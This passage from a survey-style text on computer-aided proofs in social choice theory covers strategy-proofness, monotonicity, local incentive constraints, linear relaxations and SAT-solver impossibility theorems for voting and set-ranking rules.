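We can repair the formula by numbering the steps and defining chains of at most k victories in terms of chains of at most k − 1. With m alternatives, m − 1 steps are enough. No statement then depends on itself, and the two encodings admit the same rules again. The lines for w and v above also depend on each other, but through "not", so they create a choice between the two statements and neither can support itself.

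### Strategy-proofness and monotonicity

Different axioms can also admit the same rules. In the best-known example, Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that a choice rule on the full domain is strategy-proof if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that a winner keeps winning unless another alternative rises above it on some ballot.

One direction holds on every domain of strict rankings. *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a short proof. Suppose that a wins and one voter then changes their ballot without moving anything from below a to above it. If another alternative b now won, the old ballot must have ranked a above b, by strategy-proofness. The new ballot would also rank a above b, so a voter who truly had the new ranking could get a by reporting the old one, which contradicts strategy-proofness. So a must still win. Changing one ballot at a time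 extends this to any number of voters.

For the converse, suppose a voter gets a by telling the truth and gets b, which they prefer, by lying. If they instead submit a ballot with b first and a second, b wins, because nothing has risen above b compared with the false ballot. But a also wins, because nothing has risen above a compared with the true one, where b was already above a. They cannot both win, so the voter could not have gained by lying.

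This proof requires a ballot with b and a in the top two places. The impossibility theorem of Sethuraman and colleagues for monotonic choice rules assumes that the domain contains such a ballot for every ordered pair, so the theorem also holds for strategy-proof rules on those domains.

The converse fails on the domain {ABCD, DBCA}. Let the rule depend only on voter 1's ballot, electing C if it is ABCD and B if it is DBCA. Monotonicity does not restrict this rule, because changing the ballot from ABCD to DBCA lifts D above the winner C, and changing it back lifts A above the winner B. But if voter 1's true ranking is ABCD, they can report DBCA and get B instead of C.

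*The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness* (Klaus and Bochet, 2011) gives a condition under which monotonicity does imply strategy-proofness. Single-peaked domains satisfy it, although they lack many of the ballots with b and a on top. A ballot that starts at b and follows the line to a works instead, because a voter who prefers b to a also prefers everything between them to a. The condition fails if preferences must also be symmetric, meaning that voters always prefer the alternative closer to their favourite.

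### Ontoness and Pareto efficiency

Reny's argument also explains why strategy-proofness lets a search replace ontoness with Pareto efficiency on the full domain. If a rule is onto, every alternative a wins at some profile. If the voters then switch, one by one, to ballots that rank a first, monotonicity keeps a winning, so a wins whenever everyone ranks it first. This property is unanimity, which Reny calls Pareto efficiency, and it holds on every domain.

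To prove Pareto efficiency in the stronger sense used here, suppose that everyone prefers a to b but b wins. If every voter moves a to first place and b to second, b still wins by monotonicity, but a must win by unanimity, which is a contradiction. The proof again uses ballots that a restricted domain may not contain.

For example, let two voters decide whether to build a pool and whether to build a gym. There are four alternatives: both, only the pool, only the gym, and neither. The domain consists of the eight *separable* rankings, in which a voter's opinion of the pool does not depend on whether the gym gets built, and vice versa. Kumar, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Local-global equivalence in voting models*, list these rankings. Consider the rule that builds each facility only if both voters want it. It is onto, and it is strategy-proof because a false answer about a facility can only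 change the outcome for that facility in the unwanted direction. Now suppose the voters have these rankings:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only pool | both | neither | only gym |
| 2 | only gym | both | neither | only pool |

The rule builds neither, although each voter would rather have both. Replacing ontoness with Pareto efficiency would therefore eliminate a rule that the original axioms allow.

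Pareto efficiency does not always imply ontoness either. It does so only if every alternative comes first in some allowed ranking. On the domain {ABC, BAC}, everyone always prefers A to C, so a Pareto efficient rule never elects C.

### All lies or only adjacent swaps

With five alternatives, a voter can submit 119 false rankings. Only four of them are *adjacent* to the true one, meaning they swap two neighbouring alternatives. On the full domain, ruling out gains from these four also rules out gains from the other 115. Carroll (2011) and Sato (2013) established this independently, in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?* and *A sufficient condition for the equivalence of strategy-proofness and nonmanipulability by preferences* respectively.

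The proof starts with a single swap, in which a voter moves c from just below b to just above it. If the rule allows no gains from adjacent swaps in either direction, the winner either stays the same or changes from b to c, because any other change would benefit a voter who truly had one of the two rankings. Adjacent swaps can turn the true ranking into any false one by reversing each pair on which the two rankings disagree once, and no other pairs. Every swap then moves some c above some b that the voter truly prefers to c. At each step the winner stays the same or gets worse for the voter, so the lie cannot help.

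With two voters and three alternatives, this reduces the number of distinct pairwise constraints from 756 to 360. There are 72 pairs of profiles that differ by one adjacent swap on one ballot. Each pair has nine combinations of winners, of which four are allowed: the three in which the winner stays the same, and the change from b to c. Each of the other five needs one constraint, which gives 72 × 5 = 360 in total.

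Carroll also concludes that if a rule on the full domain is manipulable at all, then at some profile a voter can find a successful lie by trying all the adjacent swaps. This is quick if the rule's winners are easy to compute, even for rules that are supposed to be hard to manipulate because finding a successful lie takes too much computation.

The two encodings admit the same rules with no successful lies, but they can count different numbers of successful lies under other rules. Under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking, voter 1 has four successful lies, and two of them replace the true ranking CAB with ABC, which is not adjacent to it. A program that penalised only adjacent lies would count just the other two, and could select different optimal rules.

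On a restricted domain, the path of swaps in the proof may not exist. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with five rankings. With different letters, and without two alternatives that never move, their example is

ABCDE, BACDE, BACED, BAECD, ABECD.

Each ranking is adjacent to the next, and there are no other adjacent pairs. A rule that elects A when voter 1 reports the first ranking, and B otherwise, allows no gains from adjacent swaps. But if voter 1's true ranking is the last one, voter 1 can report the first and get A instead of B. The only path between these two rankings swaps A and B and later swaps them back, and swapping them back helps voter 1.

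Kumar and colleagues also found the exact condition under which adjacent swaps are enough for choice rules. For any two allowed rankings and any alternative a, there must be a path of swaps within the domain from the first ranking to the second. Along this path, a may change places at most once with each alternative that the first ranking puts below it. A computer can check this in time polynomial in the number of alternatives and rankings, so a programmer can test a domain before leaving out constraints. The single-peaked domain meets the condition. With two voters and three alternatives on a line, using only adjacent swaps reduces the number of distinct pairwise constraints from 208 to 120.

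The equivalence fails completely on the *circular domain*, an example used in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (Panda, Pramanik and Saxena, 2025). Four alternatives lie on a circle, and each voter ranks them by starting at their favourite and going around in either direction. None of the eight rankings is adjacent to another, so a program that encodes only adjacent swaps has no constraints for strategy-proofness. With two voters, unanimity fixes the winner at 16 of the 64 profiles and leaves 4^48 rules, about 8 × 10^28. If the program encodes all lies, only the two dictatorships remain.

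Sometimes the weaker requirement is the intended one. Panda and colleagues consider voters who cannot submit a ballot far from their true ranking, and ask which domains still force every unanimous rule to be dictatorial. They prove that such a domain must meet two conditions. First, adjacent swaps must connect all its rankings. Second, when rankings are grouped by whether adjacent swaps can connect them without changing the favourite, each group must be one adjacent swap away from rankings with at least two other favourites. The full domain meets both conditions, while the single-peaked domain fails the second.

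### The same rules but different relaxations

Equivalent encodings can have different linear relaxations. A fractional solution assigns a probability to each alternative at each profile, so it describes a lottery rule. The two forms of strategy-proofness allow very different lottery rules.

The pairwise constraints have the form x[P,a] + x[P',b] ≤ 1, so any values of at most one half satisfy them. For example, a rule could ignore voter 2 and give probability one half to each of the two alternatives that voter 1 ranks lowest. If voter 1's ranking is ABC, the rule selects B or C, but voter 1 could get A or B by reporting CBA. The upper-set constraints reject this rule and, by Mennle and Seuken's theorem, accept exactly the strategy-proof lottery rules.

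The upper-set constraints also imply the pairwise ones. Suppose the voter prefers b to a, and let U contain b and everything the voter ranks above it. Write x[P,U] for the total probability of the alternatives in U. Then

x[P',b] ≤ x[P',U] ≤ x[P,U] ≤ 1 − x[P,a].

The middle step is the upper-set constraint, and the last one holds because a is not in U.

The difference remains when we add Pareto efficiency. Suppose voter 1 reports ABC and voter 2 reports CBA. B looks like a compromise, and the pairwise relaxation allows it a probability of one half. The upper-set relaxation forces its probability to zero, as three more profiles show:

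| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACB | CBA | t | 0 | 1 − t |
| ACB | CAB | t | 0 | 1 − t |
| ABC | CAB | t | 0 | 1 − t |
| ABC | CBA | t | 0 | 1 − t |

In the first three rows, Pareto efficiency excludes B. Between the first and second rows, voter 2 keeps C on top, so the probability of C stays the same. Between the second and third, voter 1 keeps A on top, so the probability of A stays the same. The last profile differs from the first only in how voter 1 orders B and C, so A again has probability t. It differs from the third only in how voter 2 orders A and B, so C has probability 1 − t, which leaves B with probability 0.

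Restricting the constraints to adjacent swaps affects the two relaxations differently. The table gives the number of constraints for two voters and three alternatives on the full domain, counting duplicates in the pairwise form once:

| Form | All lies | Adjacent swaps | Same choice rules? | Same relaxation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 756 | 360 | yes | no |
| Upper-set | 720 | 288 | yes | yes |

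In the upper-set form, the earlier proof also works for lotteries. When a voter moves c above b, probability can move only from b to c, so each swap away from the voter's true ranking makes the lottery worse for that voter or leaves it unchanged.

In the pairwise form this fails. Let a rule ignore voter 2 and assign A, B and C the following probabilities, depending on voter 1's ballot:

- ABC gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.
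- ACB gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.
- CAB gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
- The other three ballots give one third each.

The largest probabilities on two adjacent ballots never add up to more than 1, so the rule satisfies all 360 constraints. But a voter with the ranking ABC prefers A to C, and the constraint for reporting CAB fails because 0.6 + 0.6 is greater than 1.

On restricted domains, even the upper-set relaxation can grow when the choice rules stay the same. An example by Carroll has only three rankings. Suppose the program includes upper-set constraints between the first and second rankings and between the second and third, but not between the first and third. The following lottery rule for one voter satisfies them:

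| Ballot | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| BACD | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| DBAC | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

A voter with the ranking ABCD can double the probability of A by reporting DBAC, which benefits them if they care mostly about A. Omitting the constraints does not allow this kind of manipulation under any choice rule. No pair of alternatives switches order more than once in the sequence of rankings, so the sequence meets the condition of Kumar and colleagues, which also applies when neighbouring rankings differ by more than one swap. They give a larger example, with ten rankings of eight alternatives, in which neighbouring rankings always differ by a single swap.

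On some domains, the relaxation adds only mixtures of choice rules. On the full domain, Gibbard's theorem on lotteries implies that every solution of the upper-set relaxation with Pareto efficiency is a mixture of dictatorships. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) proves a similar result for an odd number of voters when every profile has a Condorcet winner. In that setting, any strategy-proof lottery rule that can elect every alternative is a mixture of dictatorships and the rule that elects the Condorcet winner.

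### Symmetry by averaging

The rule that elects a randomly drawn voter's favourite is anonymous and neutral, and it solves the upper-set relaxation with Pareto efficiency, although the 0–1 program has no anonymous solution. Lottery rules can have this symmetry because they can be averaged.

Any solution of the relaxation without constraints for anonymity and neutrality can be averaged into an anonymous and neutral one, provided the remaining constraints treat all voters and all alternatives alike. Renaming the voters and alternatives throughout the table then gives another solution. With two voters and three alternatives, there are 2 × 6 = 12 renamings, including the one that changes nothing. The average of the 12 resulting tables satisfies every linear constraint that they all satisfy. It is also anonymous and neutral, because a further renaming only reorders the 12 tables. For example,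 if voter 1 is a dictator in the original table, voter 1 is a dictator in six of the tables and voter 2 in the other six. Their average picks one of the two voters with equal probability and elects that voter's favourite.

If the relaxation has a solution, it therefore also has a symmetric one, and the same is true of optimal solutions if the objective treats voters and alternatives alike. Mennle and Seuken use this argument to show that anonymity need not make a lottery rule easier to manipulate or worse at reaching the designer's goal, provided that the goal is anonymous. Merging the variables that anonymity and neutrality make equal also reduces the program from 108 variables to 12.

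In a 0–1 program, the same step can remove every solution, because an average of zeros and ones is usually a fraction. The only rules that satisfy Pareto efficiency and strategy-proofness are the two dictatorships, and neither is anonymous. Even without strategy-proofness, the symmetric program has no solution, because it requires values of one half at {ABC, BAC}.

Averaging over the names of the alternatives also requires a domain that the renamings leave unchanged. If A, B and C lie on a line, swapping A and B turns the allowed ranking CBA into CAB, which is not single-peaked. Only the swap of A and C, which reverses the line, maps the domain to itself. For two voters, this swap turns the rule that elects the leftmost favourite into the rule that elects the rightmost. Averaging these two rules again gives the random choice between the voters' favourites, but here both rules are anonymous.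 This domain also has a choice rule that is symmetric under both swapping the voters and swapping A and C. It elects the median of the two favourites and an imaginary vote for B.

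## Exhaustive proofs for single winners and rankings

A solver can show that no suitable choice rule exists for two voters and three alternatives, but this doesn't settle whether one exists for three voters or four alternatives. To prove a general impossibility theorem, researchers combine the search with a lemma they prove by hand. The lemma shows that any suitable rule for more voters or alternatives can be converted into a suitable rule for fewer. So if the solver has shown that no suitable rule exists in the smaller case, known as the *base case*, none exists in the larger cases either.

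### Turning a large rule into a small one

Geist and Peters's teaching example includes a short lemma of this kind. Its base case is the earlier result that no choice rule for three voters and three alternatives satisfies both strategy-proofness and the majority criterion. Suppose a choice rule f satisfied both axioms for four alternatives A, B, C and D. We could then define a rule for A, B and C by adding D at the bottom of every ballot and electing whatever f elects.

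The new rule satisfies the majority criterion because the voters' first places have not changed. It is strategy-proof because a lie that succeeds under the new rule would also succeed under f. The majority criterion also makes f onto, and every strategy-proof and onto choice rule on the full domain is Pareto efficient, so f never elects D, which everyone ranks last. The new rule would therefore be a suitable choice rule for three alternatives, which the solver has ruled out. The same step leads from five alternatives to four, and so on, so the impossibility holds for three voters and any number of alternatives above three.

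Changing the number of voters is often harder. Common methods are to copy a voter or to add two voters with opposite ballots, but Geist and Peters know of no direct argument for their example. The theorem still holds for more voters because it follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In other cases no such lemma can exist, for instance because the impossibility holds only for odd numbers of voters.

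### Two lemmas for Arrow's theorem

*Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems* (Tang and Lin, 2009) introduced the method with a new proof of Arrow's theorem. The theorem also follows from the circle of six inequalities given earlier. Kalai and Muller had already reduced the number of voters to two, but a computer search also needs a fixed number of alternatives. Tang and Lin prove one lemma that reduces the number of voters and another that reduces the number of alternatives.

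To reduce the number of alternatives, the proof starts with a ranking rule f for at least four alternatives that satisfies unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship. For each alternative a, let f_a be the rule that adds a at the bottom of every ballot, applies f, and deletes a from the output. Each f_a satisfies unanimity and independence but could have a dictator, so the proof needs an a for which f_a has no dictator.

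Suppose that removing b makes voter 1 a dictator. Voter 1 is not a dictator under f, so at some profile f orders two alternatives c and d against voter 1's ballot. Instead of b, we remove an alternative e other than b, c and d. By independence, f_e still orders c and d against voter 1 at that profile, so voter 1 is not a dictator under f_e. No other voter is a dictator under f_e either, because at least two alternatives remain besides b and e, and voter 1 decides their order. So f_e satisfies all three axioms.

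This argument needs four alternatives to start with, so it cannot go below three. With two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority rule satisfies all three axioms.

To reduce the number of voters, suppose that f satisfies the axioms for at least three voters. Merging two of them, so that both always cast the same ballot, gives a rule for one fewer voter that still satisfies unanimity and independence. Tang and Lin show that at least one merger produces no dictator. Suppose instead that every merger produces a dictator, and consider the three ways of merging two of voters 1, 2 and 3.

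If all three mergers have the same dictator, f orders some pair against this voter's ballot at some profile. At least two of voters 1, 2 and 3 agree on that pair. By independence, merging them does not change the pair's order, so the merged rule also orders the pair against the ballot of its supposed dictator.

If the dictators differ, some profile produces a cycle. Suppose voter 2 dictates when we merge voters 1 and 2 or voters 1 and 3, but voter 1 dictates when we merge voters 2 and 3. Let voters 1, 2 and 3 cast the ballots CAB, ABC and ACB.

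- Voters 1 and 2 agree about A and B, so f must order these two as voter 2 does, with A above B.
- Voters 1 and 3 agree about B and C, so f must again follow voter 2 and put B above C.
- Voters 2 and 3 agree about A and C, so f must follow voter 1 and put C above A.

Tang and Lin give similar ballots for the other combinations. Together, the two lemmas show that Arrow's theorem holds in general if it holds for two voters and three alternatives.

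### The 94 rules that satisfy independence

For the base case, Tang and Lin wrote a Prolog program that fills in the table of a ranking rule one profile at a time. Whenever the entries so far violate an axiom, the program goes back and tries a different output. In less than a second, it found every rule that satisfies unanimity and independence.

| Axioms | Ranking rules |
|---|---|
| None | 6^36 ≈ 10^28 |
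| Independence | 94 |
| Independence and unanimity | 2 |
| Independence, unanimity and non-dictatorship | 0 |

The two rules in the third row are the dictatorships. The number 94 surprised Tang and Lin because it suggests that independence, rather than unanimity, accounts for most of the impossibility. The 94 rules are the two dictatorships, two *inverse dictatorships* (which reverse one voter's ballot), six constant rules, and 84 rules with exactly two outputs.

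One can check the number 84 by hand. The two outputs of such a rule differ only in the order of two neighbouring alternatives, and six pairs of rankings differ in this way. By independence, the choice between the two outputs depends only on how the two voters order those two alternatives. The voters can order them in four ways, so there are 2^4 = 16 ways to assign an output to each case. Two of these assignments are constant, which leaves 14 for each pair of rankings, or 6 × 14 = 84 rules in total.

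Tang and Lin also checked the base case with the SAT solver Chaff2. Their formula uses two types of statement: that a voter prefers a to b at a given profile, and that the output ranks a above b there. It has fewer than a thousand such statements, but translating it into clauses produced 35,973 variables and 106,354 clauses. The solver found the formula unsatisfiable in less than a second.

### A theorem suggested by the output

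The list of 94 rules led Tang and Lin to a new theorem. Take any ranking rule that satisfies independence, for any number of voters and alternatives, and look at how it orders any three of the alternatives. One of three things must be true:

- One voter dictates the order of the three.
- The order is always the reverse of one voter's.
- At most two orders ever occur, and they differ on at most one pair.

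The enumeration proves this for two voters, and a lemma that again merges two voters extends the result to any number of voters. No separate lemma is needed for more alternatives, because the theorem is about three alternatives at a time.

Arrow's theorem follows. Unanimity rules out the last two possibilities, so every set of three alternatives has a dictator. Two sets that share a pair must have the same dictator, because only one voter can decide that pair. A chain of such overlaps connects any two sets, so the same voter is the dictator for all of them.

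The theorem also implies Robert Wilson's 1972 result. Instead of unanimity, Wilson assumes only that for any a and b, the output ranks a above b in at least one profile. This rules out the last possibility, because if only one pair ever changes its order, the other two pairs are fixed. The rule must then be a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship.

Chatterjee and Sen (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, call the new theorem the only result of this type they know of that assumes independence alone. They doubt that anyone could have conjectured it without a computer. Tang and Lin are more cautious and note that it is closely related to a lemma of Wilson's. They also report finding two other theorems by computer, both of which follow immediately from known ones.

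### Monotonic rules and Sen's theorem

Tang and Lin adapted the two lemmas to the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem that every Pareto efficient and monotonic choice rule for three or more alternatives is dictatorial. Their program found 17 monotonic choice rules for two voters and three alternatives, which matches Endriss's count of strategy-proof rules. Again, only the two dictatorships are Pareto efficient.

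They also proved Amartya Sen's theorem on the "Paretian liberal". In this theorem, the output must give every set of alternatives a best member, but it doesn't have to be a ranking. Sen shows that no rule can do this and satisfy unanimity if at least two voters each decide the order of some pair of alternatives, such as whether to plant lilies or roses in their own garden.

For example, suppose that voter 1 can put A above B, voter 2 can put C above D, and their ballots are DABC and BCDA. Each voter uses this power. Both prefer B to C and D to A, so unanimity puts B above C and D above A. This completes a cycle, so none of the four alternatives is best.

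The lemma for this theorem removes an alternative that is in neither voter's pair. The two pairs can contain four different alternatives, so such an alternative is guaranteed to exist only when there are at least five. The computer therefore has to check two base cases, with three and with four alternatives.

### Where the reduction fails

According to Chatterjee and Sen, the method works best when the only rules to exclude or find are simple ones, such as dictatorships. They expect reducing the number of alternatives to be much harder on the single-peaked domain, where the good rules elect medians.

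The reduction can fail even for theorems about dictatorships. To find the domains on which every strategy-proof and unanimous choice rule is dictatorial, it is enough to study two voters, but not enough to study three alternatives. Chatterjee and Sen used a SAT solver to confirm that with three alternatives, the full domain is the only such domain. With four alternatives, the much smaller circular domain also allows only dictatorial rules for two voters, so a search over three alternatives would miss domains of this kind.

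### Searching through combinations of axioms

Tang and Lin needed new lemmas for each theorem. Geist and Endriss found a single lemma that covers many axioms, which let them search automatically for theorems in an area related to voting (*Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*).

They study how a person who ranks individual objects might rank sets of those objects, when the person will receive one object from a set but cannot influence which one. Voters face this problem when, for instance, an election ends in a tie and they do not know how it will be broken.

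The best-known result here is a 1984 theorem by Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg. It shows that with six or more objects, no ranking of the sets of objects, even one with ties, satisfies both *dominance* and *independence*. Dominance requires that adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and that adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Independence, which is unrelated to Arrow's independence axiom, requires that adding the same new object to two sets never reverses their order.

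There are about 1.5 × 10^97 ways to rank the 63 non-empty sets of six objects if ties are allowed. The formula for this case needs only 4,005 variables, one for each ordered pair of sets and one for each ordered pair of objects. A SAT solver found the formula unsatisfiable in about five seconds.

### Which axioms survive when objects disappear

To extend such results to more objects, Geist and Endriss take a ranking of sets for a larger number of objects, remove some objects, and keep only the sets that contain none of them. They then ask which axioms still hold. The answer depends on how one can write the axiom in logic:

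- It may say "for all objects" or "for all sets" without restriction, because a statement about all of them remains true when there are fewer.
- It may say "there is an object" only if it also requires the object to belong to a set that the axiom has already mentioned. If that set remains, so do all its members.
- It may not say "there is a set".

Geist and Endriss call such axioms *existentially set-guarded*. The first half of dominance, for example, requires that for every set and every object x, either the set contains an object that is not worse than x, or adding x improves the set. The phrase "contains an object" meets the condition, but "there are at least three different objects" does not, and can become false when objects are removed. The axioms also may not refer to the set of all objects, because removing an object changes that set.

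If a combination of such axioms is contradictory for some number of objects, it is contradictory for every larger number. Non-dictatorship in Arrow's theorem is an example of why these restrictions matter. It requires that for each voter there is a profile at which the output differs from that voter's ballot, and removing an alternative can eliminate the difference. Tang and Lin therefore had to choose carefully which alternative to remove in their lemma.

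### The 84 impossibilities

Geist and Endriss selected 20 axioms from the literature, all of which meet the condition. These form about a million combinations, which they tested for up to eight objects, giving roughly 8.4 million cases. At one second per case, the search would have taken about 100 days. It took about one day because the results for most cases follow from the results for others. A contradictory combination remains contradictory when axioms or objects are added, and removing axioms from a consistent combination leaves it consistent.

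The search found 312,432 contradictory combinations. They all contain at least one of 84 minimal ones, which become consistent if one removes any axiom or reduces the number of objects:

| Smallest number of objects | Minimal impossibilities |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 36 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 6 | 22 |
| 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 |

The list includes the Kannai–Peleg theorem and another known result. The other 82 entries are not all independent discoveries, because some of the 20 axioms imply others and several entries therefore follow immediately from stronger ones. The search would miss any contradiction that first appears with nine or more objects. It also leaves out neutrality, which Geist and Endriss could not express in their logical language.

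The most striking entry contradicts a published theorem. It uses four axioms:

- *Simple dominance*: if x is better than y, then {x} is better than {x, y}, which is better than {y}.
- *Independence*, as above.
- *Simple uncertainty aversion*: an object is better than a set of two objects of which one is better and one is worse than it.
- *Simple top monotonicity*: if x is better than y, and both are better than z, then {x, z} is better than {y, z}.

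In 2000, Walter Bossert, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu published a proof that these axioms characterise the ranking of sets that compares their worst objects first and then their best. Three years later, Ritxar Arlegi pointed out that this ranking violates independence. The search by Geist and Endriss showed that no ranking satisfies all four axioms when there are at least four objects.

Once they knew the axioms were contradictory, they easily found a proof by hand. Let A be better than B, B better than C, and C better than D.

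1. By uncertainty aversion, {B} is better than {A, C}. Adding D to both sets, independence makes {B, D} at least as good as {A, C, D}.
2. By dominance, {C, D} is better than {D}. Adding A to both sets, independence makes {A, C, D} at least as good as {A, D}.
3. So {B, D} is at least as good as {A, D}. But by top monotonicity, {A, D} is better than {B, D}.

Other entries show how the number of objects needed for an impossibility depends on the axioms. Adding simple uncertainty aversion to the axioms of the Kannai–Peleg theorem lowers this number from six to four, while replacing independence with some weaker forms raises it to eight.

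### Strategy-proof ranking rules

Lederer applies the method to a much larger base case, in work whose conference version he wrote with Manuel Eberl. He proves that no ranking rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof if there are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters, or four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four.

As before, a lie succeeds if it reduces the Kemeny distance between the output and the voter's true ranking. Even Kemeny's rule, which here returns the whole ranking closest to the ballots, allows such lies. Suppose that the ballots of five voters are

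ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA, ADCB.

The rule returns DABC, with a total distance of 13. DABC differs from the fourth voter's ranking, BCDA, on four pairs. If the fourth voter reports CBDA instead, the rule returns CDAB, which differs from BCDA on only three pairs.

With two voters and five alternatives, there are 14,400 profiles and 120 possible outputs for each, or 1,728,000 combinations of a profile and an output. Unanimity leaves 227,880 of these, which is the number of variables in Lederer's formula. The formula has 59,445,060 clauses, most of which encode strategy-proofness in the same pairwise form as for choice rules. SAT solvers found this formula, and the one for four voters and four alternatives, unsatisfiable in less than a minute.

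Two constructions extend these base cases. One builds a rule for fewer alternatives from a rule for more. It adds the missing alternatives to the bottom of every ballot in a fixed order, applies the larger rule, and deletes the added alternatives from the output. By unanimity, they also come last in the larger rule's output, in the same order. They add nothing to the distance between the output and any ballot, so any successful lie under the smaller rule would also succeed under the larger one.

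A strategy-proof rule for 2k voters gives a strategy-proof rule for two voters, which replaces each voter with k copies and applies the larger rule. If one of the two voters lies, we can treat the lie as k copies changing their ballots one at a time. Because the larger rule is strategy-proof, no single change can bring the output closer to the voter's true ranking, so all the changes together cannot either. The same construction turns a rule for 4k voters into one for four. The proof assistant Isabelle has verified both constructions and both base cases.

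### The cases that remain

The table shows whether anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof ranking rules exist for two or more voters:

| Alternatives | Voters | Does a rule exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | any number | yes |
| 4 | 3 or 5 | yes |
| 4 | 4, 8, 12, … | no |
| 4 | all other numbers | not covered |
| 5 or more | 2, 4, 6, … | no |
| 5 or more | 3, 5, 7, … | not covered |

Kemeny's rule with suitable tie-breaking is strategy-proof for up to three alternatives. The SAT solver found the rules for three and five voters. These rules show that with four alternatives, the impossibility for four voters does not extend to five, so a general argument from even to odd numbers of voters may not exist.

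Lederer also proves an impossibility for odd numbers of voters and at least five alternatives, but only by strengthening unanimity to *near unanimity*, which requires the output to rank a above b whenever all but at most one voter prefer a to b. Fixing one voter's ballot in such a rule for an odd number of voters would produce a unanimous rule for an even number, which the theorem excludes.

No rule can satisfy near unanimity alone when there are at least as many alternatives as voters. With three voters, near unanimity requires the output to follow every majority, which is impossible in Condorcet's profile because the majorities form a cycle. Longer cycles of the same kind rule it out for more voters. The result therefore adds something only when there are more voters than alternatives.

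The impossibility for ranking rules also depends on anonymity. Non-dictatorship, which is enough in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, is not enough here, because Athanasoglou and colleagues have constructed ranking rules that are unanimous, strategy-proof and non-dictatorial but treat voters differently.

Lederer's other impossibility theorem replaces anonymity and unanimity with *majority consistency*, which requires the rule to return the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form one. The proof by hand uses nine voters, four alternatives and two profiles that differ only in the ballot of voter 3, which is DBAC in the first and DBCA in the second. Each profile has five neighbouring profiles, in which one voter has changed their ballot and the majorities form a ranking. Strategy-proofness between a profile and its neighbours then eliminates 23 of the 24 possible outputs, leaving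 ADCB for the first profile and DCBA for the second. But if voter 3's true ranking is DBAC, the first output is at distance 3 from it and the second at distance 2, so voter 3 gains by reporting DBCA.

This proof extends to any larger number of alternatives, and to all numbers of voters from nine upwards except 10, 12, 14 and 16. For four alternatives, a computer search found the same contradiction with three and four voters. Adding pairs of voters with opposite ballots, which does not affect the majorities, extends this result to every larger number of voters. The construction that adds alternatives fails here because majority consistency does not force the added alternatives to the bottom of the output when the majorities form a cycle. With five or more alternatives, the theorem therefore does not cover three to eight, 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters.

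## Exhaustive proofs for tied winners and committees

Because of Condorcet's profile, no choice rule can be both anonymous and neutral, but a rule that allows ties can return {A, B, C} for that profile. A *set rule* (called an irresolute social choice function in the literature) returns a non-empty set of winners for every profile. A lottery or a chairperson might then pick the final winner from the set.

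As with ranking rules, strategy-proofness for set rules requires an assumption about how voters compare outcomes. A voter with the ranking ABC surely prefers {A} to {B, C}, but may or may not prefer {A, C} to {B}. If voters can compare fewer sets, fewer lies count as successful, so strategy-proofness is easier to satisfy and an impossibility theorem is stronger.

### The Kelly and Fishburn comparisons

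Under the *Kelly comparison*, a voter prefers a set X to a set Y if they like everything in X at least as much as everything in Y, and something in X more than something in Y.

Under the *Fishburn comparison*, a voter prefers X to Y if every alternative in X but not Y is at least as good as everything in Y, and everything in X is at least as good as every alternative in Y but not X. Again, at least one of these preferences must be strict.

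Suppose a voter with the ranking ABC compares {A, B} with {A, B, C}. Under Fishburn, the voter prefers {A, B}, because {A, B} only leaves out C, the worst alternative. Under Kelly, the sets are incomparable, because the first contains B and the second contains A, which the voter prefers to B.

The two comparisons fit different beliefs about how ties are broken. Kelly's fits a voter who knows nothing about the method and so cannot rule out that it picks B from {A, B} but A from {A, B, C}. Fishburn's fits a voter who knows that a chairperson breaks all ties by one strict ranking, but not what the ranking is. If the chairperson ranks C first, dropping C from {A, B, C} helps the voter, and otherwise it makes no difference. If the voters knew the ranking, the set rule and the chairperson together would amount to a choice rule, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply.

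If X is better than Y under Kelly, it is also better under Fishburn, so Fishburn-strategy-proofness is the stronger requirement. Voters can compare more sets if they know that a lottery gives every tied alternative the same chance. A voter with the ranking ABC then prefers {A, C} to {B, C}. These sets are not comparable under Fishburn, because a chairperson with the ranking BCA would pick C from the first and B from the second. An impossibility for Fishburn therefore also holds for even-chance lotteries.

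### Majority graphs instead of profiles

A direct encoding of voting rules that return a set of winners has one variable for each pair of a profile and a possible set of winners. Five alternatives and seven voters give about 3.6 × 10^14 profiles with 31 possible sets each, far too many to write down. Using one variable per alternative instead of per set would reduce the number of variables, but each clause for strategy-proofness would need ten terms instead of two.

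Brandt and Geist (2016), in *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*, made the search feasible by considering only *majority-based* rules. These rules are neutral, and their outcome depends only on which alternative in each pair a majority prefers. With an odd number of voters, every profile reduces to a *majority graph*, which has an arrow from each alternative to every alternative it beats. Because the rules are neutral, the winners for one graph determine the winners for all graphs that differ from it only in the names of the alternatives, so the formula needs variables for only one graph from each such group.

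| Alternatives | Sets of winners | Majority graphs | Graphs up to renaming | Ways to assign winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | 4 | 50,625 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,024 | 12 | ≈ 10^18 |
| 6 | 63 | 32,768 | 56 | ≈ 10^101 |
| 7 | 127 | 2,097,152 | 456 | ≈ 10^959 |

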